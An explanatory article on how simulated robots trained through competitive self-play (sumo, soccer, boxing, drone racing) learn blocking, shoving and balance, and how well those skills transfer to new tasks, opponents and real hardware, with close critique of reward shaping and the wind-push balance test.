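# Transfer of skills learned in simulated physical competition to new tasks and real robots

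## The games, the robots and the kinds of transfer

Engineers can teach a simulated robot to move by making it compete against another one in a ring, on a pitch or on a race course. A program scores each match, and over a very large number of matches the robots learn to block, shove, dodge and stay on their feet without anyone specifying those movements in advance. Engineers then want to know whether the same controller works on a different task, against an unfamiliar opponent or on a physical robot. Roboticists call all of these *transfer*, although they are quite different.

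### Learning from reward

Nearly all of this work uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each time step the program receives an observation (joint angles, speeds, perhaps the position of a ball), sends out an action (commands to the motors) and gets back a number, the reward. The function that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network. One run from a starting position to a fall, a goal or a time limit is an *episode*. Training adjusts the network so that the policy collects more reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximize as the expected value of

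Σ γ^t r_t

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.995, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 60 percent of an immediate one.

A *sparse reward* depends only on an outcome, such as winning. It matches the designer's goal exactly, but an untrained humanoid learns little from it because it moves at random and falls over long before it can win. Designers therefore often add a *shaping reward* for behaviour along the way, such as moving forward or staying upright. This complicates later claims about transfer, because a robot that keeps its balance after training in a fighting game may have learned this from the fighting or from a bonus for standing up.

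### Adding an opponent

With two learners, the problem becomes a game. If one player's gain always equals the other's loss, the game is *zero-sum*; otherwise it is *general-sum*. Most robot contests are nearly zero-sum. In the sumo game in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), both players receive the same penalty for a draw as for a defeat. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) defines its drone race as general-sum, and a drone that passes a gate in second place still earns some reward.

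What does an opponent do to the learning problem? Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, give a short derivation. Freeze the opponent's policy, π_foe. Let s be the state of the game, a the agent's action and b the opponent's. The physics carries s to a new state s′ with probability P_game(s′ | s, a, b). Averaging over everything the frozen opponent might do gives

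P(s′ | s, a) = ∫ π_foe(b | s) P_game(s′ | s, a, b) db

and b has dropped out of the left-hand side. A fixed opponent is then just part of the environment, like a slippery floor, and training against it is ordinary one-agent learning. The converse matters more for transfer: swap the opponent and the agent is in a new environment, even if gravity, friction and the rules are all as before.

*Self-play* trains an agent against current or past copies of itself, so the environment changes as the agent improves. An agent that plays only its newest copy faces an opponent that keeps changing, so designers keep an *opponent pool* of earlier policies and draw from it. Bansal and colleagues sampled old versions at random. Rho and colleagues chose the latest version with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and split the remaining probability evenly among the older ones.

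### Simulators and games

A physics simulator tracks the position and speed of every body part, calculates the forces from gravity, motors and contact, moves the scene forward by a small fraction of a second, and repeats. Bansal and colleagues used MuJoCo, a simulator that ran on ordinary processors. Isaac Lab, from the chip maker NVIDIA, runs many copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor. NVIDIA (2025) reports in *Isaac Lab* that its predecessor, Isaac Gym, cut training times from days to hours. Self-play needs this speed. Peterson, Allred and colleagues (2025) trained for 10^10 steps in *HARL-A*, a set of robot contests built on Isaac Lab. If each step stood for a fiftieth of a second, a single physical robot would need more than six years of continuous play to match that.

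Five games come up again and again:

- Sumo: each player tries to knock the other down or push it out of a round arena. Bansal and colleagues used two bodies, a four-legged "ant" with 8 motorized joints and a humanoid with 17.
- Kick-and-defend: a simulated penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper, from the same paper.
- One-against-one soccer: Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put two miniature humanoids on a pitch of 5 by 4 metres.
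- Humanoid boxing: two robots try to land blows on each other. Rho and colleagues built one version and Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, another, both with the Unitree G1, a commercially built humanoid.
- Drone racing: two quadcopters, each weighing 32 grams in the experiments of Pasumarti and colleagues, fly through a course of gates, and the faster one earns more.

### Four changes under one name

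Once a humanoid has finished its sumo training and its network has been frozen so that it learns nothing more, there are four ways to move it to a new setting.

A trained agent can be given a new task. Bansal and colleagues had their sumo humanoid stand in gusts of wind with no opponent in the ring, which changed the goal and the forces but not the body or simulator. The network still had inputs for the opponent's position and joints, and the experimenters filled these with zeros. A relative position of zero puts the opponent on top of the agent, so a failure in the wind might come from the strange input rather than poor balance. Peterson and colleagues also pad unused inputs with zeros, but they do it early in training, so those values are not new to their networks.

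The policy can face an opponent from outside its own training history, such as one trained in a separate run with different random starting values. Only π_foe changes in the equation above. Wins against its own past copies are weak evidence of this kind of transfer, because a policy can specialize in the habits of its training partners.

Another test is to load the humanoid's network, trained in MuJoCo, into a different physics engine and count how often it still wins. The rules and the body are nominally identical, but the two engines compute contact and friction differently, so P_game shifts. This differs from rebuilding the game in a new simulator and training new policies there, as Peterson and colleagues did when they recreated sumo in Isaac Lab for four-legged robots and wheeled rovers.

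Last, a trained policy can drive a real machine. Everything the simulator got wrong about contact, motors, sensors and timing then changes at once. If the opponent is also a physical robot, its movements change too, so a real match partly tests transfer to a new opponent as well as to hardware. The number of motors matters too, because a policy for 17 motors outputs 17 commands, and a robot with 20 motors cannot use them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes transfer to a new body as depending on a compatible set of actions or on adapting the model. For this reason, researchers who plan to use hardware usually start from a simulated copy of a particular robot rather than a generic body like the ant or humanoid of the early sumo work.

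Any of the four can be *zero-shot*, meaning the policy gets no further training in the new setting. Haarnoja et al. and Pasumarti et al. both put policies on real robots this way. The term applies only to the policy, so a zero-shot transfer may still involve weeks of earlier work on the simulator, or external cameras to locate everything for the robot. Both projects used such cameras.

### The gap between simulation and hardware

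Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people tend to run together. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The *performance gap* is the difference in how well a given policy does in each:

G = |J_sim − J_real|

where J is the expected total reward. The phrase *sim-to-real gap* will mean the performance gap from here on. A simulator can be crude and the gap small, provided the policy tolerates the errors. G can also mislead, since a policy that fails equally badly in both worlds has a gap of zero. One needs J_real itself, and preferably a comparison policy on the same machine.

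The survey lists many causes, several of which matter especially for contact sports. Simulators usually treat bodies as perfectly rigid and use simplified models of touch, such as contact at single points. They also tend to assume that motors deliver torque instantly. Real motors lag, signals arrive late, and battery voltage drops under sudden load, such as when a robot is trying to catch itself. Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting errors in the model. Competition plausibly increases this risk, because training rewards any trick that wins matches, even a physically impossible one.

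The most common remedy is *domain randomization*. The designer trains the policy in many simulators, each with its own values for friction, mass, delay and other parameters, written ξ and drawn from a chosen distribution p(ξ). A policy that works across these simulators has a fair chance of working on the real robot if the real values lie within the range. A refinement, automatic domain randomization, starts from calibrated values and widens or narrows the range according to how the policy performs at its edges. Neither version helps with an effect that nobody thought to vary, and *Physical AI* points out that success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee transfer to untested ones.

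Researchers measure the gap for one behaviour with a *set piece*, a short test repeated many times from a fixed starting position. For example, Haarnoja and colleagues gave their robot ten seconds to get up from the ground and score, and ran the same test in simulation and on the pitch. A full match would be harder to interpret because no two go the same way.

### Skill, strategy or disposition

The other half of the problem is identifying what transfers. If the sumo humanoid does well in a new setting, the reason might be good balance, an ability to respond to opponents or a habit of shoving learned in sumo, and each calls for a different test.

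A *motor skill* is a movement ability that works whether or not an opponent is present. The natural test is to remove the opponent, or hide it from the controller, and see whether the movement still works. Rho and colleagues designed their robots' controller so that part of it never observes the opponent. A *high-level policy* observes both players and picks one of five or six movements every ten steps. A *low-level policy* turns that choice into motor commands using only *proprioception*, the robot's sensing of its own joints, orientation and motion. However, the low-level policy was trained with a reward that included the game score, so its movements may still suit fighting better than other tasks.

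A robot that trains through competition may owe some of its skills to other training. The low-level controller in the boxing robots of Yin and colleagues learned from motion capture of professional boxers before any match took place. Self-play then trained the robots to choose among movements the controller could already make, so a clean punch is weak evidence of what competition teaches. Attributing a skill to competition requires a comparison with an agent that has the same body and a similar network but trained alone.

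An *opponent-dependent strategy* is behaviour that changes with what an opponent is doing and helps to beat it. Overtaking and blocking in a drone race are examples, whereas flying fast is a skill. A test for such a strategy changes only the opponent. In one set piece, Haarnoja and colleagues placed a motionless opponent next to the ball, and in the control trials they placed it away from the ball. If the robot takes a different path in the two cases, the opponent's position is the reason. Because the opponent is motionless, the robot cannot merely be reacting to being pushed. A different path does not show that the behaviour helps to beat the opponent, so one would also want evidence that the detour stops goals.

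Game theory has a formal relative of this distinction. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that the result of any such game between players v and w splits into two parts:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

The function f is a rating that applies equally against every opponent. The term c is cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a player's advantages over some opponents are cancelled by its disadvantages against others. A policy that wins mostly through f should cope with unfamiliar opponents, but one that relies on c may not. The two terms correspond only loosely to skill and strategy, since a tactic that works against everyone also raises f.

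A *competitive disposition* is a tendency to obstruct or strike others that persists in a task where doing so earns nothing. It is the hardest of the three to establish. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a study of language models rather than robots, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, meaning its systematic tendencies to behave in a certain way. They measure propensities with easy tasks, so that a wrong answer reflects a tendency and not a lack of ability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly counts an agent as pursuing the wrong goal only if it was capable of pursuing the right one. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When moved to mazes with more keys than it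 could ever use, the agent kept collecting keys before opening the remaining chests.

In the equivalent test for the sumo humanoid, it would have to walk to a mark while another robot stands harmlessly to one side, leaving the path clear. The experimenter would first check that the humanoid can walk there when alone. If it then leaves its path to shove the bystander, and a humanoid that was not trained in competition does not, that is evidence of a disposition.

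Even then, the shoving fits the definition but may be only a habit that a little practice would remove. A frozen policy never receives the reward as an input, so unless something in its observations marks the task as new, it will keep shoving even though shoving is no longer rewarded. Stronger evidence would come from training the humanoid further on the walking task, with no reward for contact, and checking whether it still shoves after it has learned to walk well.

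## How self-play in simulation produces blocking, shoving and balance

A robot may learn to shove because shoving wins matches or because its designers rewarded shoving directly. Telling which requires checking each term of the reward. Most of this section follows the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, because they published their full reward and later projects borrowed their games and training method.

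### Four games and their rewards

Each game has two players and ends with a large reward or penalty:

- Run to Goal: the players start face to face, each with a goal on the far side of the other. The first to arrive gets +1000 and the other gets -1000. If neither arrives, both get -1000.
- You Shall Not Pass: the pitch is the same, but one player, the blocker, only has to stop the other. A runner who gets through earns +1000 and costs the blocker 1000. If the blocker succeeds, the runner gets -1000 and the blocker gets +1000 if it is standing at the end, or 0 if it is not.
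- Sumo: the winner gets +1000 and the loser -1000. A draw costs both players 1000.
- Kick and Defend: a goal earns the kicker +1000 and a successful defence earns the defender the same, with -1000 for the other player. The goal is 6 units wide. A defender that strays more than 3 units from it ends the game and loses 1000.

A successful defender in the last game can also earn two bonuses, 500 points for touching the ball and 500 for still being upright. Bansal and colleagues added the bonuses because these made the defending look more realistic. A defender that makes a save and stays upright gets 2000 points in total. If the shot misses without its help, it gets 1000, or 1500 if it is still upright. The bonuses partly explain why the trained defender gets a hand or leg to the ball and stays on its feet.

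The humanoid has 23 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) but only 17 motors. The other six degrees of freedom are the position and orientation of its whole body, which it can change only by pushing against the floor or the opponent. An untrained humanoid falls within a few steps, whereas the ant has a low body and stays up even when its motors act at random.

Each player observes its own joint angles and speeds, the contact forces on its body, and the opponent's relative position and joint angles. In sumo it also observes both players' distances from the edge and the time remaining. For sumo and the penalty game, Bansal and colleagues used a network with a memory of recent steps, because networks without memory had done poorly in earlier trials. Memory plausibly helps a player judge how the opponent is moving, since the listed observations include the opponent's position but not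 its speed.

In each round of training, many copies of a game run in parallel until they have produced 409,600 time steps of experience. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then estimates whether each action led to a better or worse result than expected, and makes the better actions more likely. PPO also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20 percent in one round, which helps prevent a run of lucky results from ruining the policy. Because the largest reward comes only at the end of a match, Bansal and colleagues based these estimates on whole matches instead of short stretches.

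### Learning to stand before learning to win

A beginner rarely wins by accident, so PPO has few wins to reinforce at first. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a shaping reward for basic movement, which they called the exploration reward, and phased it out:

r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) I[t = T] R

Here s_t is the exploration reward at step t and R is the result of the match. The indicator I[t = T] equals 1 on the last step and 0 on all others. The weight α_t falls linearly to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, or the first 1000 in Kick and Defend. This is typically only 10 to 15 percent of training, but 500 rounds amount to about 205 million time steps.

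For the sumo humanoid, the exploration reward was

s_t = C − 0.1‖a‖² − d

plus a very small penalty for contact forces. C is +5 if the centre of the body is at least 1 unit above the floor and -5 if it is lower, a is the list of motor commands, and d is the distance from the centre of the ring. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, the company's own summary of the project, explains where this came from: the researchers took an existing reward for walking, removed the term for speed and subtracted the distance from the centre.

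In round 50, α is 0.9. If the humanoid is standing 1 unit from the centre midway through a match and the penalty for its motor commands is 0.2, then s_t is 5 − 0.2 − 1 = 3.8, and the reward for that step is 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42. If its body had sunk below the threshold, s_t would be −6.2 and the reward −5.58. Winning adds only 0.1 × 1000 = 100 points on the last step, about as much as standing still for 29 steps.

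By round 1000, α is zero, so the humanoid receives no reward for the same step in the middle of the match, whether it is upright or sagging. The final step brings +1000 or -1000. Balance still matters only because a player that falls loses.

The humanoid received a direct reward for standing during the first 500 rounds, so competition did not teach it to stand from scratch. Any account of how the same policy later keeps its footing in simulated wind has to include that reward. Competition could add the ability to stay up while another robot pushes.

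Bansal and colleagues also varied the positions of the ball and players only a little at first, then gradually increased the variation. Kickers never learned to kick when the positions varied widely from the start, and when the positions were fixed, they learned a kick that worked for only one placement of the ball. Increasing the variation gradually solved both problems.

### Agents that kept the exploration reward

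To test how much phasing out the exploration reward mattered, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents on the full exploration reward plus the match result throughout. They played the two groups against each other at several points in training, averaging over 800 games each time. The agents that moved to the match result alone won clearly in both sumo and Kick and Defend. The others learned more slowly and settled into odd habits. Sumo players stood up and moved to the centre of the ring, defenders stayed upright without defending, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

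A rough calculation shows why standing still is attractive. Suppose a sumo match lasts at most 500 steps and neither player attacks. With the figures above and the discount factor of 0.995, each player earns about 698 points for standing until time runs out. The penalty for a draw comes so late that discounting shrinks it to 82 points, which leaves 616. An attack that settles the match at step 100 yields about 300 points for standing until then, plus 609 for a win or minus 609 for a loss. Attacking is therefore better only if it succeeds at least 76 percent of the time, and two evenly matched copies will each succeed about half the time. Without the exploration reward, attacking is better if it succeeds more than about 43 percent of the time, because the alternative is a penalized draw.

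The kicker's habit has a similar cause. Its exploration reward subtracted both the kicker's distance from the ball and the ball's distance from the goal line. A good kick immediately puts the ball farther from the kicker, whereas carrying the ball keeps it close and steadily brings it nearer the goal line.

This comparison is good evidence that a permanent shaping reward can hold back competitive play. It is weaker evidence for Bansal and colleagues' broader conclusion that the behaviours came mostly from competition, because both groups trained against opponents and neither shows what an agent would learn alone.

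Later projects kept the gentle start but varied the details. *CompetEvo* (2024), a study of fighting robots whose bodies also evolve, uses the same linear shift from movement rewards to match results. Yin and colleagues had their boxing humanoids practise on an opponent that stood still, because self-play between beginners was unstable. In drone racing, Pasumarti and colleagues found that adding a competition reward to a permanent dense one did not help.

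Whether a shaping reward is needed depends on the game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without one in an online strategy game, with four runs each. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by 150 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 70 percent of games. After 48 hours, the lead was down to 90. The final agent, trained only on wins and losses, became superhuman. However, a beginner at this game is much more likely to win by chance than a humanoid, which can fall over.

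A closer comparison for robots is the game of tag in Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*. Two simulated Unitree G1 humanoids chase and evade each other, with 5 points at stake for a tag and a 10-point penalty for falling or leaving the arena. The pursuer also earns 0.001 points for each metre it closes. There is no bonus for standing or walking, yet the robots learned to chase, lunge, dodge and dive. The penalty for falling probably helped them learn to stay upright, as a standing bonus would, since even a beginner falls often enough to learn from it. The result comes from a single training run, and Hogg and colleagues warn that some of the stranger movements may exploit errors in the simulated contact.

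### Choosing the opponent

A player also needs opponents of about the right strength. When Bansal and colleagues trained ants in Run to Goal against only the newest version of the opponent, one ant pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against a pool of older versions was more stable.

They then tested how far back to go. If v is the number of the latest version, the opponent's version number comes from

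Uniform(δv, v)

with δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the opponent is always the newest, at δ = 0.5 it can be anything from the more recent half of the history, and at δ = 0 any version will do. In round 4000, for example, δ = 0.5 gives opponents from rounds 2000 to 4000. Zhang and colleagues list this scheme in their survey as δ-uniform self-play.

For each body, Bansal and colleagues trained four sumo agents with different values of δ and played them against one another. They took 30 snapshots of each agent, 100 rounds apart, starting after round 3000, and averaged each win rate over 800 matches. The table shows the share of matches that each agent won and lost against the other three; the rest were draws.

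| δ | Opponents drawn from | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Newest version only | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | Most recent fifth | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | Most recent half | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 0.0 | Entire history | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Training against only the newest opponent gave the lowest win rate for both bodies. Humanoids did best when trained against opponents from the recent half of the history, and ants when trained against opponents from all of it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that humanoids learn little from very early opponents because an untrained humanoid falls over and loses without being pushed, whereas an untrained ant in a small ring is still an obstacle that a player has to push out.

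Each setting seems to have had only one training run per body, so small differences, such as the ants' 0.36 against 0.34, could easily be due to chance. The humanoids' larger gap, 0.63 against 0.25, is hard to attribute to chance.

Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, looked for a better way to choose opponents than at random. They trained several agents side by side and matched each with whichever of the others it did worst against. In a simple grid version of soccer, agents that faced random past opponents learned slowest, because they played so many games against weak ones. The new method also produced higher-rated sumo ants for the same amount of experience per agent. However, training four agents together took 10.8 hours, compared with 2.4 hours for one agent with the older methods. All the ants started from imitations of already trained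 players.

Hogg and colleagues weight each stored opponent by (1 − p)², where p is the learner's win rate against it. An opponent that the learner beats half the time is 25 times as likely to be chosen as one it beats 90% of the time. They also had to balance the two roles, because chasing is much easier than escaping. When the evader was winning less than half the time, the program gave the learner more practice at evading. Without this adjustment, the pursuer soon won consistently.

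*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) uses a card game to compare training against the current version of an agent with training against stored older versions. Playing the current version worked slightly better, by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points in three comparisons. The card game doesn't involve physical balance, so this is weak evidence about sumo, but it is a reason not to treat any one value of δ as a general rule.

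### What the robots learned to do

Ants in Run to Goal blocked each other, braced themselves and used their legs to topple the opponent. Humanoids in the same game mostly avoided contact and ran, though they sometimes collided hard and tried to recover. In You Shall Not Pass the blocker learned to raise a hand in the runner's path, and the runner eventually learned to duck.

Sumo humanoids took up a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In a different training run, one humanoid charged and the other stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers learned to lift the ball high with their feet and moved quickly left and right before shooting, while defenders moved in response and put their arms and legs in the way.

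Bansal and colleagues observed these behaviours in their agents and showed them in videos, but they did not count how often a blocker raised its hand or how many charges the sidestep defeated. They note that different random seeds (the starting values for a run) often led to somewhat different behaviour, so self-play can produce the sidestep at the edge but may not do so in every sumo agent.

Some of the descriptions also go beyond what a video can show. Bansal and colleagues describe the kicker's side-to-side movement as fooling the defender, but the kicker might be adjusting its feet. Researchers could test this by putting the kicker in front of an empty goal, and then in front of a defender that moves independently of the kicker. If the movement is as common in these conditions as it is against a normal defender, and wins no extra goals against the normal defender, it is not a feint.

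### When the reward pays for the shove

The exploration rewards help to distinguish behaviours that were rewarded directly from those learned through competition. In Run to Goal, they depended on an ant's own speed, posture, effort and distance from the goal. No term rewarded harming the opponent, and one slightly penalized contact forces. An ant that topples its rival with a leg must therefore have learned to do so because it helps to win. The same applies to shoving and head-butting in sumo, where the early reward depended only on the player's own posture, effort, contact forces and position.

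Blocking is less clear-cut because it was rewarded directly from the start. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker's exploration reward increased with the runner's distance from its goal, so for the first 500 rounds the blocker earned points at every step for keeping the runner away. The defender in the penalty game similarly earned more while the ball was far from the goal line. These rewards did not specify a method, and the policy learned the raised hand on its own.

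RoboSumo looks almost the same on video and has a quite different reward. Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) built it for *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, a study of how agents adjust to opponents that are still learning. Its players have four, six or eight legs. A win is worth +2000, a loss -2000 and a draw -1000. To speed up early learning, each player also gets

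- a penalty at every step that grows as the opponent gets closer to the centre of the ring
- a reward for its speed towards the opponent
- a reward proportional to the square of the total force on the opponent's torso
- a penalty for large motor commands, to prevent jittery movement.

The agent also earns some reward for staying near the centre. Charging and hitting therefore earn reward even in a match the agent loses. Because the force is squared, one step at double force earns as much as four steps of steady pushing, even if the steady push would do more to move the opponent out of the ring. Al-Shedivat and colleagues kept these rewards at test time too, because their agents continued learning between rounds and the method relied heavily on frequent rewards.

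RoboSumo's shaping rewards would have given its ants a reason to ram each other even if matches had no winner. This makes RoboSumo poor evidence that shoving emerges from the goal of winning, though it isn't a flaw in a study of adaptation. The experiments of Zhong and colleagues have the same problem because they kept the shaping rewards and used the difference between the two players' totals.

Robot boxing systems usually reward hitting even more directly, since it is the point of the sport. An early version of the system by Yin and colleagues rewards the contact force on the opponent's torso minus the force on the robot's own torso. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) describes a fight between two humanoids in which each hit on the head or torso earns points in proportion to its force, and a knockdown earns 50 more. Another rule stops a player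 from collecting points by holding a hand or foot against the opponent for more than a second.

In the sumo game of Peterson and colleagues, only some of the robots' tactics were rewarded directly. The four-legged robots first learn to walk to a target. Each robot then learns to push a block out of the ring, with rewards for approaching the block and for moving it towards the edge. In the third stage, an opponent replaces the block, and the reward depends solely on who leaves the ring. Other tactics appeared later without any specific reward. Wheeled rovers went for the legs of the four-legged robots, which in turn used their limbs to drag rovers out of the ring.

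The difference matters when looking for a competitive disposition. If a RoboSumo ant rammed a harmless bystander, the cause could be competition or the reward for force. An ant trained to strike a motionless dummy might ram the bystander too. One could separate the two causes by training the same body in the same ring with and without the rewards for approach and force, then measuring how hard and how often each version strikes when striking does not help it win.

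## Balance recovery without an opponent

A humanoid that has learned to withstand an opponent's shoves in sumo might also withstand other pushes. Bansal and colleagues tested this by putting their trained sumo humanoid in simulated wind and comparing it with a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent.

### The wind test

The sumo humanoid stood in an empty ring, with zeros in place of its observations of an opponent. It had 50 time steps to settle. A force F then hit it, and a fresh one followed every 50 steps, with the force fading in between:

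F_t = F when t is a multiple of 50

F_t = 0.9 F_{t−1} otherwise

The force falls by more than half within seven steps, and less than 1% remains when the next gust begins. The "wind" is therefore a series of up to nine sharp shoves, so the test is more like sumo than its name suggests. The force pointed away from the centre of the ring in half the episodes and towards it in the other half. An episode ended when the humanoid's body sank to a height of 0.5 or less, when it left the ring, or after 500 steps.

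The walking humanoid had the same type of network and also learned through PPO. Bansal and colleagues pushed it in its walking direction in half the episodes and in the opposite direction in the other half. The table gives the mean number of steps before a fall over 200 episodes, with standard deviations. The last column is the ratio of the two means after subtracting the first 50 steps from each, because neither humanoid was pushed during those steps.

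| Force F | Sumo agent | Walking agent | Ratio | Ratio without the free steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 ± 146 | 179 ± 54 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 327 ± 150 | 139 ± 42 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 400 | 247 ± 143 | 116 ± 32 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 181 ± 114 | 103 ± 23 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 600 | 123 ± 57 | 95 ± 20 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

After the first gust, the sumo agent stayed up two and a half to three times as long as the walker at every force except the strongest. At a force of 200, the sumo agent's average episode lasted until the seventh gust and the walker's until the third. At 600, the walker typically fell before the second gust, and the sumo agent fell soon after that gust. OpenAI wrote in its summary that walkers "would fall over immediately", which is roughly accurate at 600 but not at 200, where the walker stayed up for about 129 steps after the first gust.

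Each mean covers 200 episodes, so its standard error is at most about 11 steps, and chance variation between episodes cannot explain the gap. Chance in training might explain some of it, since the test used one sumo agent and one walker. The 500-step limit probably narrowed the gap, because many of the sumo agent's episodes at the weakest force probably reached it. If so, the mean of 372 steps understates how long the agent could have stood.

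### Problems with the walking humanoid as a comparison

The two humanoids were trained on different tasks, so the opponent was not the only difference between them. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the current version of the walking environment, says the goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. A fast walker keeps moving its weight ahead of its feet and often has only one foot on the floor, while a sumo player can plant both feet and crouch. Some of the gap may exist because the walker was in a less stable position when it was pushed.

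The walker had also never been pushed in training, whereas other humanoids had shoved the sumo agent throughout. Practice with pushes can make a large difference even without competition. In *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (2026), a humanoid controller succeeded in 62.2% of trials in which something pushed its body, compared with 23.3% for a version trained without the force-related part. Under a steady load the two were almost level, at 72.2% and 70.0%, so this training mattered mainly for sudden pushes, the kind used in the wind test.

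There are smaller problems too. The table has no row for zero force, so the wind may not have caused some of the walker's falls. Bansal and colleagues used the same end condition for both humanoids, and if that included leaving the arena, the walker could have ended an episode just by walking out of it. They also do not say how long they trained the walker.

Early in training, the sumo agent received a bonus for standing, which later faded. The walker received 5 points per step throughout training for keeping its body at the right height, so a lack of reward for staying upright does not explain why the walker fell sooner.

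The zeros in the sumo agent's input, which placed an imaginary opponent on top of it, could have helped or hindered its balance. If the policy had learned to brace whenever an opponent was very close, that bracing would partly explain the agent's good balance in the wind. Replacing the zeros with the position of a distant opponent, or with a recording of a real one, would show whether they affect its balance.

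These caveats do not change the basic finding that the balance learned in fighting was reusable. Without an opponent, the policy trained to fight stayed upright under forces it had never met in that form, and for much longer than a policy trained to walk with the same humanoid body. The comparison with the walking policy does not show whether competition was needed to produce that balance.

The missing control is a humanoid that has the same body, network and amount of training as the sumo agent but learns to stand alone while the simulator pushes it at random times from random directions. If it stayed standing in the wind as long as the sumo agent, random pushes would be as good as an opponent for learning this skill. If it fell much sooner, training against an opponent would have added something that random pushes lack.

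Bansal and colleagues could also have tested the sumo agents that kept the exploration reward throughout training. These agents had the same body, inputs and ring as the winner of the wind test, but learned little more than to stand near the centre. Putting them in the wind would have shown how much a standing reward by itself helps an agent keep its balance, but the paper reports no such test.

### Learning alone to take a push

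Random pushes have since become common in training for real-world robots, including the soccer humanoids of Haarnoja and colleagues. Several recent studies come close to the missing control, but they use different bodies and pushes, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the wind test.

The closest study, *RecoverFormer* (Liu, 2026), trained a simulated Unitree G1 without an opponent in MuJoCo, the simulator that Bansal and colleagues used. One to three seconds into each ten-second episode, a push of 50 to 200 newtons hit the robot's torso from a random direction. The reward covered posture, balance and smooth movement, with a large penalty for falling. Liu then tested the policy 200 times at each of six forces, counting a trial as a success if the robot never tilted past 45 degrees and was standing stably again within ten seconds.

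The robot recovered every time at 50 and 100 newtons. It recovered 85% of the time at 150, 79% at 200, and 68% at both 250 and 300, which are beyond the range used in training. Learning this took 5 million time steps, or about two hours on one graphics card. The sumo agents got that much experience in about 12 of their several thousand rounds.

Some of Liu's figures are inconsistent. The success rate at 150 newtons is 85% in one test and 93.5% in another that appears to be the same. The robot also succeeded more often with low friction, delayed signals and extra weight combined (99%) than with none of them, even though extra weight alone cut its success rate to 75.5%. The exact rates are therefore somewhat doubtful, but other groups' work supports the more general result that a humanoid can learn without an opponent to withstand a hard push.

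Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, used much harder pushes than Liu did. Liu's strongest push, 300 newtons for a tenth of a second, had an impulse (force multiplied by duration) of 30 newton-seconds. Lee and colleagues pushed a simulated G1 with an impulse of 99 newton-seconds, enough to change its speed instantly by 3 metres per second. Their best policy stayed up in 91.4% of trials, averaged over pushes from the front, the back and both sides.

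The word "adversarial" in the method's full name, Adversarial Dynamics Priors, refers to a second network, called a discriminator, rather than to a rival robot. Lee and colleagues first calculated examples of walking, running and turning with a simplified model that treats the robot as one rigid block. From these they took features such as the speed of the centre of mass, the angular momentum and the forces at the feet. The discriminator learned to tell short stretches of these examples from the robot's own movements. It affected the robot only through extra reward, which the robot earned when the discriminator rated its movements as close to the examples.

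Lee and colleagues compared four training methods that differed in the extra reward. All four used the same network design, PPO settings and schedule of pushes.

| Extra reward | Stayed up after a push of 99 N·s | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 10.5 s |
| Direct matching of forces and momentum | 14.1% | 9.7 s |
| Discriminator for joint movements | 73.4% | 4.8 s |
| Discriminator for forces and momentum | 91.4% | 2.5 s |

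The recovery times include a fixed penalty for each fall, so the first two give little information about how fast those robots recover when they do.

The humanoids in the first and last rows of this table both trained alone under pushes, but the first nearly always fell and the last rarely did. If a sumo agent beat a humanoid like the first, that would not show that an opponent is necessary, because a better reward might have closed the gap. The missing control would therefore be fair only if it were tuned as much as the sumo agent was.

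Performance can be sensitive to tuning. The best policy's discriminator used sequences of eight time steps. The success rate fell to 49.2% with four steps and to 33.6% with sixteen.

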